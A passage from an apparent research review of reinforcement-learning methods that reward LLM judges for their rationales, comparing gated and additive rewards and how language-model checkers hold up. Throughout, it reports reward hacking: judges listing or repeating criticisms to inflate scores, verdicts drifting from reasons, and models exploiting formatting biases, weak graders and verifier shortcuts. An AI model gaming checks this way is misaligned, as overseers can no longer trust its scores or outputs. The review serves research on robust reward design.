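The size of that improvement is uncertain because the meta-verifier used in training also produced the 0.85 and 0.96 scores. Training would not have penalized any kind of error that the meta-verifier overlooks, and the test would not have counted it. Besides changing the reward, Shao and colleagues trained the improved judge on expert ratings of analyses as a second task. This could have taught it what a sound analysis looks like even if the proof-judging reward had stayed the same.

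An average over all proofs can also hide how a judge does on invalid ones, the cases that matter most. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing models as judges of 888 university-level proofs that experts had fully annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting gave the right verdict on 78.9% of valid proofs and 73.3% of invalid ones. When the score also required a sound rationale, it stayed at 78.9% on valid proofs but fell to 55.1% on invalid ones, because about a quarter of the model's correct rejections failed the check. Across all 11 models, the drop on invalid proofs averaged 12.3 points. A judge that accepts a valid proof has no fatal error to find, so its rationale rarely fails. The flawless proofs in Shao and colleagues' test may likewise have kept the average high before and after the change.

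Kong and colleagues also trained a proof judge using GRPO, with GPT-OSS-120B providing the reward. GPT-OSS-120B compared each analysis with the expert's on the verdict, the location of the errors and the quality of the reasons. The training data included about 2,000 expert annotations and another 1,200 proofs that models had repaired on the experts' advice. The finished system runs the judge eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. It reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5, which is a strong result for a model with 35 billion parameters. But the score counts only verdicts and includes the benefit of running the judge eight times, so it is weak evidence about whether the reward improved the judge's reasons.

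### Earlier methods on equal terms

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained several earlier methods on the same base models as baselines for their own. They had 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. The outcome-only judge learned from all 60,000. The joint gate of Wang, Liu and colleagues needs human reasons for every pair, so it could use only the 12,000 with critiques. The outcome gate with a bonus could learn from all 60,000 because of its MetaRM. The table gives average verdict accuracy over seven benchmarks.

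| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Outcome-only reward | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Joint gate, 12,000 pairs | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| Outcome gate with bonus | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Neither earlier method clearly beat the outcome-only reward. The joint gate matched outcome-only training on the smaller model with a fifth of the data, so it made good use of the human critiques. But a developer who has many pairs without critiques would have gained nothing by discarding them to use the gate. The bonus method had all the data, and its results differed from outcome-only training by +0.32 and −0.23 points, which is too little to mean anything. Li and colleagues had an interest in showing their own method ahead and may have tuned the others less carefully. Even so, their results are a useful check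 on the larger gains that Wang, Liu and colleagues reported for their own gate.

EnGRICH's lead of about three points comes from several changes at once. One model lists the key points that a good critique of each pair should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. A correct verdict earns a bonus for covering the points. If every verdict in a group of outputs for the same pair is wrong, the judge revises one output using the marked list, without being told which answer won. The revision replaces the original if it reaches the correct verdict, so the judge has a correct output to learn from. Li and colleagues also subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small bonus stays small even when every verdict in the group is correct.

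In a separate run on Gemma 3 without the bonus but with everything else unchanged, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to about 68.2%. The share of correct verdicts with an unreliable critique rose from 17.14% to 25.81%, measured by the same test of overlap with human critiques that one of the audits used. Rewarding the reasons therefore helped, even in a system that already used key points to guide revisions. But under the full method, about one correct verdict in six still came with an unreliable critique.

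### A case in which the outcome-only reward improved the reasons

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge without rewarding its reasons and found that the reasons got better. Their method, TIPS, gives the judge a maths problem and a proposed solution divided into steps. The judge thinks in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then says whether the whole solution is correct. It earns 1 if that final verdict matches the known outcome and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of how it marked the steps.

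ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. After TIPS training on only 3,200 solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 on this test rose from 60.3 to 85.2, and the Instruct version's rose from 63.8 to 77.7. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training, and o1-mini scored 87.9. TIPS also improved Llama, SmolLM and DeepSeek-distilled models. Humans labeled the steps in ProcessBench, so these gains don't depend on a language model's rating of the reasons.

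The model had to write out its thinking for the training to work well. When Fan and colleagues had the Instruct model output only the labels, the same training raised its step-checking score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9, and its final verdicts got worse.

This is almost the reverse of what happened to STEP-GRM under the outcome-only reward. Both judges make a series of local decisions and then a final one, and only the final one earns a reward. The final decision has two options for both judges, so a blind guess is right about half the time on a balanced set of cases. The difference must therefore come from what earns the reward besides guessing.

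### Why checking paid in mathematics

In one of their examples, the problem is to find 0 raised to the power 5^6431564. The proposed solution gives the answer as 1 because any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. The rule is true, but the solution applies it backwards, because here 0 is the base and not the exponent. A judge could not detect this error from neat formatting or a confident tone. An untrained Qwen model found it by reading the second step, which led it to the right verdict.

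Fan and colleagues express the general condition with information theory:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)\;-\;H_b(P_e)\;-\;H(D\mid Y,R)$$

Here D is whether the solution is correct, Y is the true validity of each step, Z is the judge's written thinking, and R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts writing. The left side is how many bits of information the thinking adds about the steps. On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome is before the judge starts writing. P_e is the judge's final error rate, and H_b(P_e) is the corresponding uncertainty, which is 0 if the judge is never wrong and 1 bit if it is wrong half the time. H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain the outcome would still be to someone who knew which steps were valid.

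The proof has two parts. First, if the outcome was uncertain beforehand and the judge usually gets it right, its thinking must have supplied information about the outcome. Second, if the validity of the steps almost determines the outcome, then information about the outcome is mostly information about the steps.

Invented numbers illustrate the difference between the two tasks. Suppose that in maths the outcome is 50/50 before the judge starts thinking (1 bit), the trained judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the steps leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The thinking must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. In the invented preference data from the theory section, the neater answer wins 70% of the time and careful checking is right 75% of the time. If the model's representation already encodes neatness, H(D | R) is at most 0.88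 bits. Subtracting 0.81 bits for the 25% error rate leaves at most 0.07 bits before the last term is subtracted. That term is probably large enough to remove the guarantee, because knowing which email wins on each criterion doesn't settle how an annotator weighed the criteria.

Guessing earns no less reward in the maths task than in a preference comparison, but shortcuts earn less and careful checking earns more. This is because surface style is a weak sign of whether a solution is correct, and a known answer is a more reliable label than an annotator's preference. One invalid step also usually ruins a solution, whereas an email can be less concise than another and still be better overall.

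The theorem is weaker than the experimental result, however. D is a single yes-or-no fact, so the theorem can never guarantee more than 1 bit of information. Finding the first wrong step in an eight-step solution, or saying that there is none, means choosing among nine possibilities, which can require more than 3 bits. A judge could solve the problem itself, notice that the answers differ, and meet the guarantee without knowing where the solution went wrong. The evidence that TIPS makes judges better at locating errors therefore comes from the ProcessBench scores.

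Its results also got worse where the formula suggests they would. Fan and colleagues tested it on records of AI agents using tools, where a failure may come from something the agent never did and no single step is clearly wrong. The average gain in finding the first error was only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and on one of the four sets an 8-billion-parameter model got worse. On maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at final verdicts, but its step-checking score peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it learned to recognize wrong solutions without working out what was wrong with them. A version of the same model that had first learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 kept its gains. The researchers suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and outputs start to shorten.

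TIPS shows that an outcome-only reward doesn't have to damage a judge's reasons, which fits with the fairly high quality of Shao and colleagues' proof analyses before they added a check. But Fan and colleagues did not train a matching judge that was also rewarded for correct step labels, so their results don't show whether that reward would have improved the judge further.

### Whether the gate or the extra information helped

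In the experiments where checking the reasons helped, the better judge was usually trained with two things the outcome-only judge lacked: extra information about what good reasons look like, and a gate that controlled when its reasons could earn a reward.

| Experiment | Extra information about reasons | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Annotators' points for each pair | Joint gate |
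| Lai and colleagues | Reference rationales from Gemini 3 Pro | Joint gate |
| Shao and colleagues | Expert ratings of earlier analyses | Joint gate, with partial credit |
| Li and colleagues | Key points learned from human critiques | Outcome gate with bonus |
| Chen and colleagues | Reference criteria and the probe's verdicts | None |

The extra information alone could explain a lot. A list of four specific faults gives the judge far more information about a pair than a label, which carries at most 1 bit, and this holds under any reward that uses the list. STEP-GRM's gains without a gate show that such information can improve both reasons and verdicts when the two scores are added.

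When Li and colleagues trained judges to imitate the human critiques, Qwen3-4B was slightly less accurate than the untrained model, and both models did worse than with the outcome-only reward. Having the critiques in the training data is therefore not enough. It seems to matter that the judge writes its own reasons and gets a higher reward for better ones.

It is harder to tell how much a gate adds to this. With references that argue for the labelled answer, like those of Wang, Liu and colleagues and of Lai and colleagues, an additive reward would seldom give credit for a wrong verdict. Its main difference from a gated reward would be that it still gives some credit for a correct verdict with a bad rationale. Measuring the effect of withholding that credit would require two training runs with the same data, references and checker that differ only in how they combine the two scores.

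## Ablations: what happens when the gate is softened or removed

An ablation retrains a model with one part of the method removed. Ablating a gate can separate the effect of withholding rewards from the effect of the extra information in human critiques and checkers. Two teams report such ablations for judges. Three other papers describe related experiments on models that answer maths or legal questions, but these apply to judges only by analogy, because learning to solve a problem is a different task from learning to compare two answers.

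### Paying for the rationale when the verdict is wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge in three ways. The full method used their outcome gate, which gives the rationale bonus only when the verdict is correct. The second version removed the gate, so a rationale could receive the bonus even when the verdict was wrong. The third gave no reward for rationales. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on seven benchmarks.

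| Benchmark | With gate | Without gate | Verdict reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 73.81 | 72.96 | 71.25 |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.57 | 55.29 | 54.40 |
| SCAN-HPD | 68.22 | 69.44 | 67.09 |
| HREF | 69.26 | 68.18 | 66.50 |
| LitBench | 65.83 | 65.12 | 65.40 |
| WQ-Arena | 54.16 | 53.37 | 53.14 |
| WPB | 55.21 | 55.39 | 53.25 |
| Average of all seven | 63.44 | 62.82 | 61.58 |

The paper calls the loss from removing the gate substantial, and its table shows the average falling from 64.81 to 62.82. But the first average leaves out WPB, and the second includes it. Over all seven benchmarks, the gap is 0.6 points instead of 2.0, and the ungated judge did better on two of them. The ungated judge also kept about two-thirds of the gated judge's improvement over the judge trained on verdicts alone, so most of the benefit in this experiment came from rewarding rationales rather than from the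 gate.

Other small changes had a larger effect. In separate runs from the same base model, doubling the learning rate of the MetaRM (the model that predicts rewards where no human critique exists) and updating it twice as often per round lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. Wang, Wang and colleagues report one score per benchmark, without error bars or repeated runs, so a difference of 0.6 points could be due to chance.

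The training curves are somewhat better evidence for the gate. The gated and ungated judges improved together at first, so a short run would not have shown a difference between them. Later in training, the ungated judge's reward stopped rising and in places fell.

The gate's effect may be small because comparing rationales with a human critique already rejects most arguments for the wrong answer. About 78% of the training pairs have no critique for the MetaRM to use as a comparison, so a persuasive argument for the wrong answer is more likely to score well on them. The gate probably matters most on those pairs, but the published averages don't separate them from the rest.

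Another experiment removed the label from half of the HelpSteer3 training pairs. On those pairs, the MetaRM's prediction served as the judge's reward, while the other half kept their human critiques. Because the MetaRM had learned to predict a reward of 0 for wrong verdicts, this replaced the gate with a learned estimate of it. A Qwen judge's average accuracy was about the same without the label (55.8%) as with it (55.5%), but a Llama judge's fell from 63.6% to 61.4% when the label was removed.

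All of that drop came from RewardBench 2, where the Llama judge fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. Its average on the other six benchmarks was slightly higher without the label. A learned substitute for the label can evidently work well on most material and fail badly on one kind, which is a good reason to use the real label when one is available.

### Longer lists and repeated criticisms

Wang, Wang and colleagues also describe two ways their judges gamed the rationale score. They first tried scoring rationales by recall alone, which does not penalize irrelevant points, and the judge learned to write too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

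A judge that lists twenty faults in landlord email B, including the two that the annotators named, has a recall of 1 but an F1 of 0.18.

Recall had performed best in the team's test on 49 hand-labelled rationales, but the judges that wrote them had never trained on the measure. A checker can be accurate on such outputs and still be easy to exploit once a judge is rewarded for satisfying it.

F1 held up longer but also failed in extended training. The judge began repeating the same criticism, and its outputs grew very long. Its rationale reward rose implausibly while its verdicts became less accurate. Repetition could raise F1 if the checker counts every copy as a separate match. A judge that mentions the missing repair request, the layout and the tone has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. If it states the missing request ten times, its precision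 becomes 10/12 and its F1 rises to about 0.63, above the threshold. The researchers then told the model that measures similarity to look for repeated arguments first.

They don't say whether the outcome gate was on during these runs. If it was, the gate failed to protect accuracy. This could have happened because groups in which every verdict is correct still train the judge to score well with the checker, and that training can carry over to harder pairs. If the gate was off, the runs show only that the checker could be exploited.

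### Rewarding the rationale alone

Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the verdict from their joint gate, leaving only the score for how well the judge's reasons match the annotators' points. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. In the landlord example, it might fault email B for omitting the repair request and the baby, then declare B better and still receive full reward.

They report this in a short remark without figures, so it's unclear how often it happened or how far accuracy fell. They call it reward hacking, but a verdict that contradicted the judge's reasons earned the same reward as a consistent one, so the verdict could drift away from the reasons. GRPO also reinforces whatever verdict follows a good list of reasons.

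The result shows that training a judge to write good reasons doesn't guarantee that its verdict will follow from them. It is weaker evidence about the gate, because the run removed the verdict reward entirely. Adding the two scores would also have rewarded correct verdicts and might have prevented the contradictions just as well. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the combined signal is essential. The run supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that multiplying the scores is better than adding them.

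### A hard gate, a soft gate and no gate in mathematics

*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared all three options on one model that solves maths problems. Each problem has three linked questions, and the last usually asks for a proof. In one example, the model has to prove that a sequence of points on an 8-by-8 grid cannot include all 64 points if every step moves 3 squares in one direction and 4 in the other. The model sees solutions to the first two questions as hints during training, but gets no hints in the test.

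OpenAI's o3-mini decides whether the proof is valid (c = 1) or not (c = 0) and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5 (p). The reward is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\ p/4) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0. \end{cases}$$

The hard gate gives invalid proofs no reward. The researchers wanted it because the question already states the conclusion, so a model can copy that conclusion and add invalid steps that read well. The soft gate gives invalid proofs some reward, and the version without a gate adds the two scores.

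| Version | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 46 | Wrong answers rated 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |

The order is consistent with gates helping, but the gaps are only two and three problems. Tu and colleagues give results for separate training runs only for the hard gate, where the runs solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. In their baseline without hints, chance alone changed the count by up to five problems, as three runs that differed only in the random seed solved 11, 15 and 16.

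The hard gate's 45.65% is also the best score among nine hard-gated settings with different weights and thresholds. The other eight scored between 39.37% and 42.75%, and three of them did worse than the soft gate. Tu and colleagues take the low scores of the ungated versions as support for the gate, but the overlap between hard-gated and soft-gated scores is evidence against it.

Each training group contained only two solutions, so GRPO gives the better one the same positive advantage and the worse one the same negative advantage however far apart their rewards are. Changing the base reward from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 never changes which solution ranks higher under the hard gate, so it should have no effect on training. Yet with the rating threshold kept at 4, accuracy was 42.75% at a base reward of 0.5, 45.65% at 0.6 and 42.03% at 0.7. If the team used standard GRPO, that 3.6-point spread is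 noise, even after averaging over three runs. The gap between the hard and soft gates is only slightly larger, at 4.35 points, which further weakens the case for the hard gate.

If the ungated version kept the same weights, removing the gate could have changed training only when both solutions were invalid. Because o3-mini was instructed to rate an invalid proof no higher than 3, an invalid proof could earn at most 0.3 without the gate and a valid one at least 0.7. A valid proof would therefore always rank higher, as it does with the gate. When both proofs are invalid, the hard gate produces no update, while the ungated version gives a higher reward to whichever proof o3-mini rated higher. This is the problem additive rewards have when every solution in a group is wrong, but 46 test problems are too few to measure it.

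The 34.2% of invalid proofs that got the highest rating the rules allowed are better evidence of the danger. An ungated reward could have reinforced this polished but invalid work.

The matching figure of 0.0% for the hard gate probably counts invalid proofs that earned a reward. A hard gate rules these out by definition, so the figure doesn't show that the model's writing changed. Tu and colleagues report an average rating of 3.89 over all the test answers from this model, so some invalid proofs must have been rated above 2. Otherwise, the average could not have exceeded 3.37, even if every valid proof had received a perfect 5.

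This comparison also lacks independent grading, because o3-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 regrade answers from models trained with different hints, and the ranking did not change, but that check did not cover the three gates.

### Letting a rule limit a learned score

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes HERO, a less strict design for maths. HERO combines a fixed rule that compares the final answer with the known solution and a reward model that scores each solution on a continuous scale. The two make different mistakes. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically, the best rule accepted no wrong answers but rejected almost a third of the right ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

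HERO uses the rule to divide a group of solutions in two, and the reward model to rank the solutions within each part:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha m & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta m & \text{if the rule accepts it.} \end{cases}$$

Here m is the reward model's score, rescaled so that the lowest score in each part becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The constants α and β set the widths of the two ranges, which don't overlap as long as α + β is less than 1.

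Suppose the reward model gives scores of 2 and 6 to two answers the rule accepts, and 3 and 5 to two it rejects. Adding 1 for acceptance gives totals of 3 and 7 for the accepted answers and 3 and 5 for the rejected ones, so a rejected answer beats an accepted one. With α and β both at 0.1, HERO gives the accepted answers 0.9 and 1.1 and the rejected ones −0.1 and 0.1, so the reward model's scores can no longer lift a rejected answer above an accepted one.

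Tao and colleagues report that blending the two signals without limits made training unstable and was ineffective, and that their ablations confirm that the learned score must stay within limits set by the rule. On problems that are hard to check, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. These gaps of about 9 and 12 points are much larger than those in the other experiments here, but they include the benefit of combining the two signals as well as any benefit of the limits.

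HERO's formula uses the learned score to rank even the answers its rule rejects, so it is not a hard gate, although Tao and colleagues write in their introduction that the score refines learning only among accepted answers. When the rule rejects every answer in a group, the rewards range from −α to α and the reward model alone determines the update, which an outcome gate is designed to prevent. Making α small does not weaken this update, because GRPO's normalization cancels α.

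HERO's results are therefore evidence against always giving wrong answers the same reward. Ranking them makes sense in its setting because the rule rejects many answers that are right but in an unexpected format, and a reward model can identify some of these. Whether to do the same with judges depends on how reliable the labels are. If annotators often choose the worse answer, ranking the verdicts marked wrong by the quality of their reasons could recover some sound judgments, but with reliable labels it would mostly train the judge to defend bad choices.

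The method also uses a weight between 0.5 and 2 to give more influence to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. As written, the weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, so GRPO's normalization would cancel it. To have the intended effect, it must apply to the advantages after normalization, as its name ("variance-aware advantage reweighting") suggests.

### Rewarding appearance with no check on correctness

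A reward that ignores correctness is the opposite extreme from a hard gate. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions, such as whether a court has jurisdiction, and rewarded it for writing that looked like a lawyer's. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and measured each count against the untrained model's typical output.

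The smoothed reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, with drops on all 16 tasks. The average answer grew from 107 words to 193, and the number of citations increased about tenfold from a very low base.

Most of the fall comes from missing answers. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", which it did 90.0% of the time before training and only 10.9% afterwards. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. The 65.7% figure is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set just one of five answers was right, so it is unclear whether the model's legal ability changed.

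Sahoo and Shenk call this "strategic abstention", although they acknowledge a simpler explanation. The reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, but the 256-token limit stopped the model before it could write that much. Late in training, its outputs nearly filled the limit, so the model may have been cut off before it could answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right, but they leave that to future work. They also trained with only one seed.

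Either explanation fits the run in which Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the rationale. In both experiments, the reward did not depend on the final decision, and the decisions got worse. One model's verdicts stopped following from its reasons, and the other model mostly stopped giving verdicts. Because both experiments removed correctness from the reward entirely, they show the danger of leaving it out, but not how best to combine it with the other reward terms.

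Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a term for correct answers but did not test it. They calculate that its weight would have to be about 2 or more. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the surface features, while the trained model's long outputs average about 1.0, so with a smaller weight a short correct answer would still score lower than a long essay with no answer.

A gate removes the need to find that weight, but multiplying their score by correctness would rank a wrong answer, at 0, above the short correct answer, which would still get −1.1. The gated designs for judges avoid this because their rationale scores are never negative.

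Gating the citation reward on whether citations look genuine would not have helped either. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers on the smaller test set, and all 12 passed an automatic check of their form. One name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk recommend looking citations up in a case database before rewarding them.

### Guesses and polish among correct verdicts

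These experiments moderately support tying the rationale score to correctness, so that a judge can't give up accurate verdicts for better-sounding reasons. The support is strongest when the alternative ignores correctness completely. The differences from additive rewards and soft gates are small enough to be noise, except perhaps for HERO.

These ablations provide no evidence that a gate stops lucky guesses, because they vary either the reward for wrong answers or whether correctness is rewarded at all. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, a judge that picks the right email by chance gets its base reward with or without the gate. In the maths experiment, a proof has to be valid to count as correct, so lucky successes are rare anyway.

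When both solutions in a group are valid, Tu and colleagues' hard gate also does not remove any advantage from polish. The solution that o3-mini rates higher still gets the higher reward, as it would without the gate. If o3-mini gives higher ratings to a confident tone, the gate does not correct for that.

To test how the gate affects guessing, a developer would have to vary the reward for a correct verdict whose rationale fails. One judge could train with a joint gate, which gives no reward in that case, and another with an outcome gate, which still gives the base reward. Both would need the same pairs, critiques and checker, and several seeds each. The developer could then use a different checker to count how many of each judge's correct verdicts still come with unsound reasons. Changing the answers' tone and layout while keeping their content fixed would show whether either judge still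 relied on style.

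## Stress on the checker: what models learn when the grader is itself a language model

The two checks in a joint gate fail in different ways. A simple program compares the judge's verdict with a stored label, but a second language model checks the rationale, and it makes mistakes. If it passes bad rationales, the judge can again earn its reward by guessing or judging by style, and its rationales become more misleading because a checker has approved them.

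Most of the evidence on how well checkers resist reward hacking is indirect, because it comes from models that write maths solutions, factual answers or contract reviews, not from judges trained with gated rewards.

### Checker accuracy before training

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested models on 49 rationales they had labelled by hand. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 49% unaided, about chance, and 86% when it was given the core points of a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less with the critique, from 73% to 92%. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, reached 73% with the critique, the same as Gemini without it.

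Lai and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as the training checker. Its agreement with Gemini 3 Pro on HelpSteer3 had an F1 of 83.5, compared with 76.4 to 81.2 for three Qwen3 models. The largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, had lower agreement than the one with 14 billion.

The number that matters most for a joint gate is q, the share of bad rationales that pass, and it can't be determined from an F1 score alone. Suppose Gemini would pass 60% of the rationales, as it did for Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. A checker that passed everything would then have an F1 of 75. If GPT-OSS-120B makes equal numbers of false passes and false rejections, its F1 of 83.5 means that about a quarter of the bad rationales pass. That share rises to 59% if all its errors are false passes and falls to zero if all are false rejections.

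Both teams took these measurements to choose a checker before training a judge against it. The measurements show how often a checker errs on ordinary rationales, but training pushes the judge toward rationales that the checker gets wrong.

### A rationale score that rose without better reviews

The closest case to a model using style to game a check on its rationale comes from a field report on contract review, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026). In the system it describes, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The second model decides whether a contract clause breaks a policy, marks the offending text and explains its decision. A third model compares that explanation with a human reviewer's.

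During one such search, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding defects did not change. The optimizer had filled the explanations with stock vocabulary that the checker scored more highly, even though the checker had a human reference for comparison. The optimizer had no description of this bias and found it through the score alone.

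The size of the jump is uncertain because Wahi's compliance suites have fewer than 20 cases each and each pass rate comes from a single run. With so few cases, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, but 13 cases can't produce 80.0%, so the two figures must cover different numbers of cases even if they come from the same suite. The optimizer changed only the model's instructions, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

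Some of the newly accepted explanations may also have been sound all along. Wahi reports that the same kind of check rejected good explanations because they lacked an expected phrase. In one case, the system and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The system's reason was that the contractor couldn't control the target, and the reviewer's was that it was the wrong type of contract. The checker rejected the system's explanation. The unchanged precision shows that the reviews got no better at finding defects, but it doesn't measure how many of the accepted explanations were wrong.

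Either way, the checker's scores depended partly on word choice. A joint gate using this checker would withhold the reward from a judge that found the right fault but described it in its own words, which would teach the judge to copy the wording that the checker scores highly.

### Formatting that passed an answer check

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a similar problem by accident while training models to answer factual questions. GPT-4o graded each response, given the reference answer. In one of 16 training runs, Qwen3-4B showed no improvement for roughly the first 400 steps. Then the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

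The model had not learned more facts. Su examined 150 of its SimpleQA answers from the end of training, and only 10 (6.7%) contained the reference answer or its main words, compared with 12 before training. GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150, including 40 that failed this word match. The match is a rough test, since a correct answer can be phrased differently, but phrasing can't explain 40 failures out of 47. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on this sample, 31%, is far below the 95% in the training curve. Su doesn't explain the difference, so the share of false acceptances at the peak is unknown.

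The trained model's answers were longer than the other models' and had many more headings, bullet points and bold phrases. To test the effect of layout, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content, then grade them again. Acceptance of the untrained model's answers rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA. This suggests that layout alone sways GPT-4o, although GPT-4o might have corrected some wrong answers while reformatting them if it knew the right ones. Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer.

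Repeated grading would not have exposed the problem. GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA answers five times and accepted 32% to 34% of them each time. A majority vote over several calls to the same checker would have reproduced its bias.

This did not happen in any of the other 15 runs, including three with the same base model and different training mixes. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a short one for checking only whether the answer matches the reference, and did not see the behavior again in many further runs. The short prompt may have helped, but the behavior had occurred in only one of 16 runs, which gives little basis for comparison.

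### How the strength of the grader matters

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school maths problems, and varied the grader. In each run, the reward came from one of eight frozen language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The grader was given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. It wrote no reasons, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

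In every pairing where Wang recorded the grader's acceptance rate, that rate rose during training. But average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. When he rewarded correct final answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points, so the grader had limited that model's improvement. The smaller model made no clear gain under either reward.

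The accepted errors were ordinary. For example, the strongest Qwen grader accepted a solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang measured the damage by how much of a grader's remaining resistance disappeared:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

F₀ is the share of wrong answers the grader accepted before training, and F is the share it accepted later. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the grader now accepts every wrong answer. He set each grader's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table gives results for the smaller model, whose accuracy before training was 33%.

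| Grader | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | h | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

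Within each family, the larger grader held up better. Across families, size was a poor predictor, since the three graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Initial accuracy was also an imperfect predictor. Two graders that initially accepted 27% of wrong answers ended at 86% and 89%, while one that started at 28% ended at 76%.

For a joint gate, the final figures matter more than the initial ones. In the earlier example, where 80% of sound rationales pass, always choosing the neater answer beats careful checking once q exceeds about 0.86. Five of these seven graders reached that level, though none started near it.

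Across all 12 pairings, graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to have a lower final h (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang could not tell whether the grader's own ability or its lead over the model it grades matters, because the two rise together in his data. He ran each pairing only two to four times. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction.

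These graders are much weaker than GPT-OSS-120B and worked without a reference, so the figures probably overstate the danger to the gates in use. But Wang cites work by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which models learned to game even the more accurate language-model verifiers for maths, especially verifiers given extra training for the task.

### Shortcuts past an exact check

Replacing the language-model grader with a program removes the risk of persuasion but not of shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about trains. The model sees a list showing each train's cars and direction, and must find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A program then tests whether the rule gives the right direction for every listed train.

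A model can pass the first check by naming the trains that go east. The researchers therefore wrote a second check that renames all the trains and cars before testing the rule, so a list of names fails but a rule about red cars still works.

They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check as its reward and one with the stricter check. Around step 250, the first copy's reward began to exceed what the stricter check would have given it, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

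The paper's results only partly support its description of such shortcuts as typical of models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, but two existing Olmo 3 models with the same kind of training took none. The training comparison also covers only one model size and one type of puzzle.

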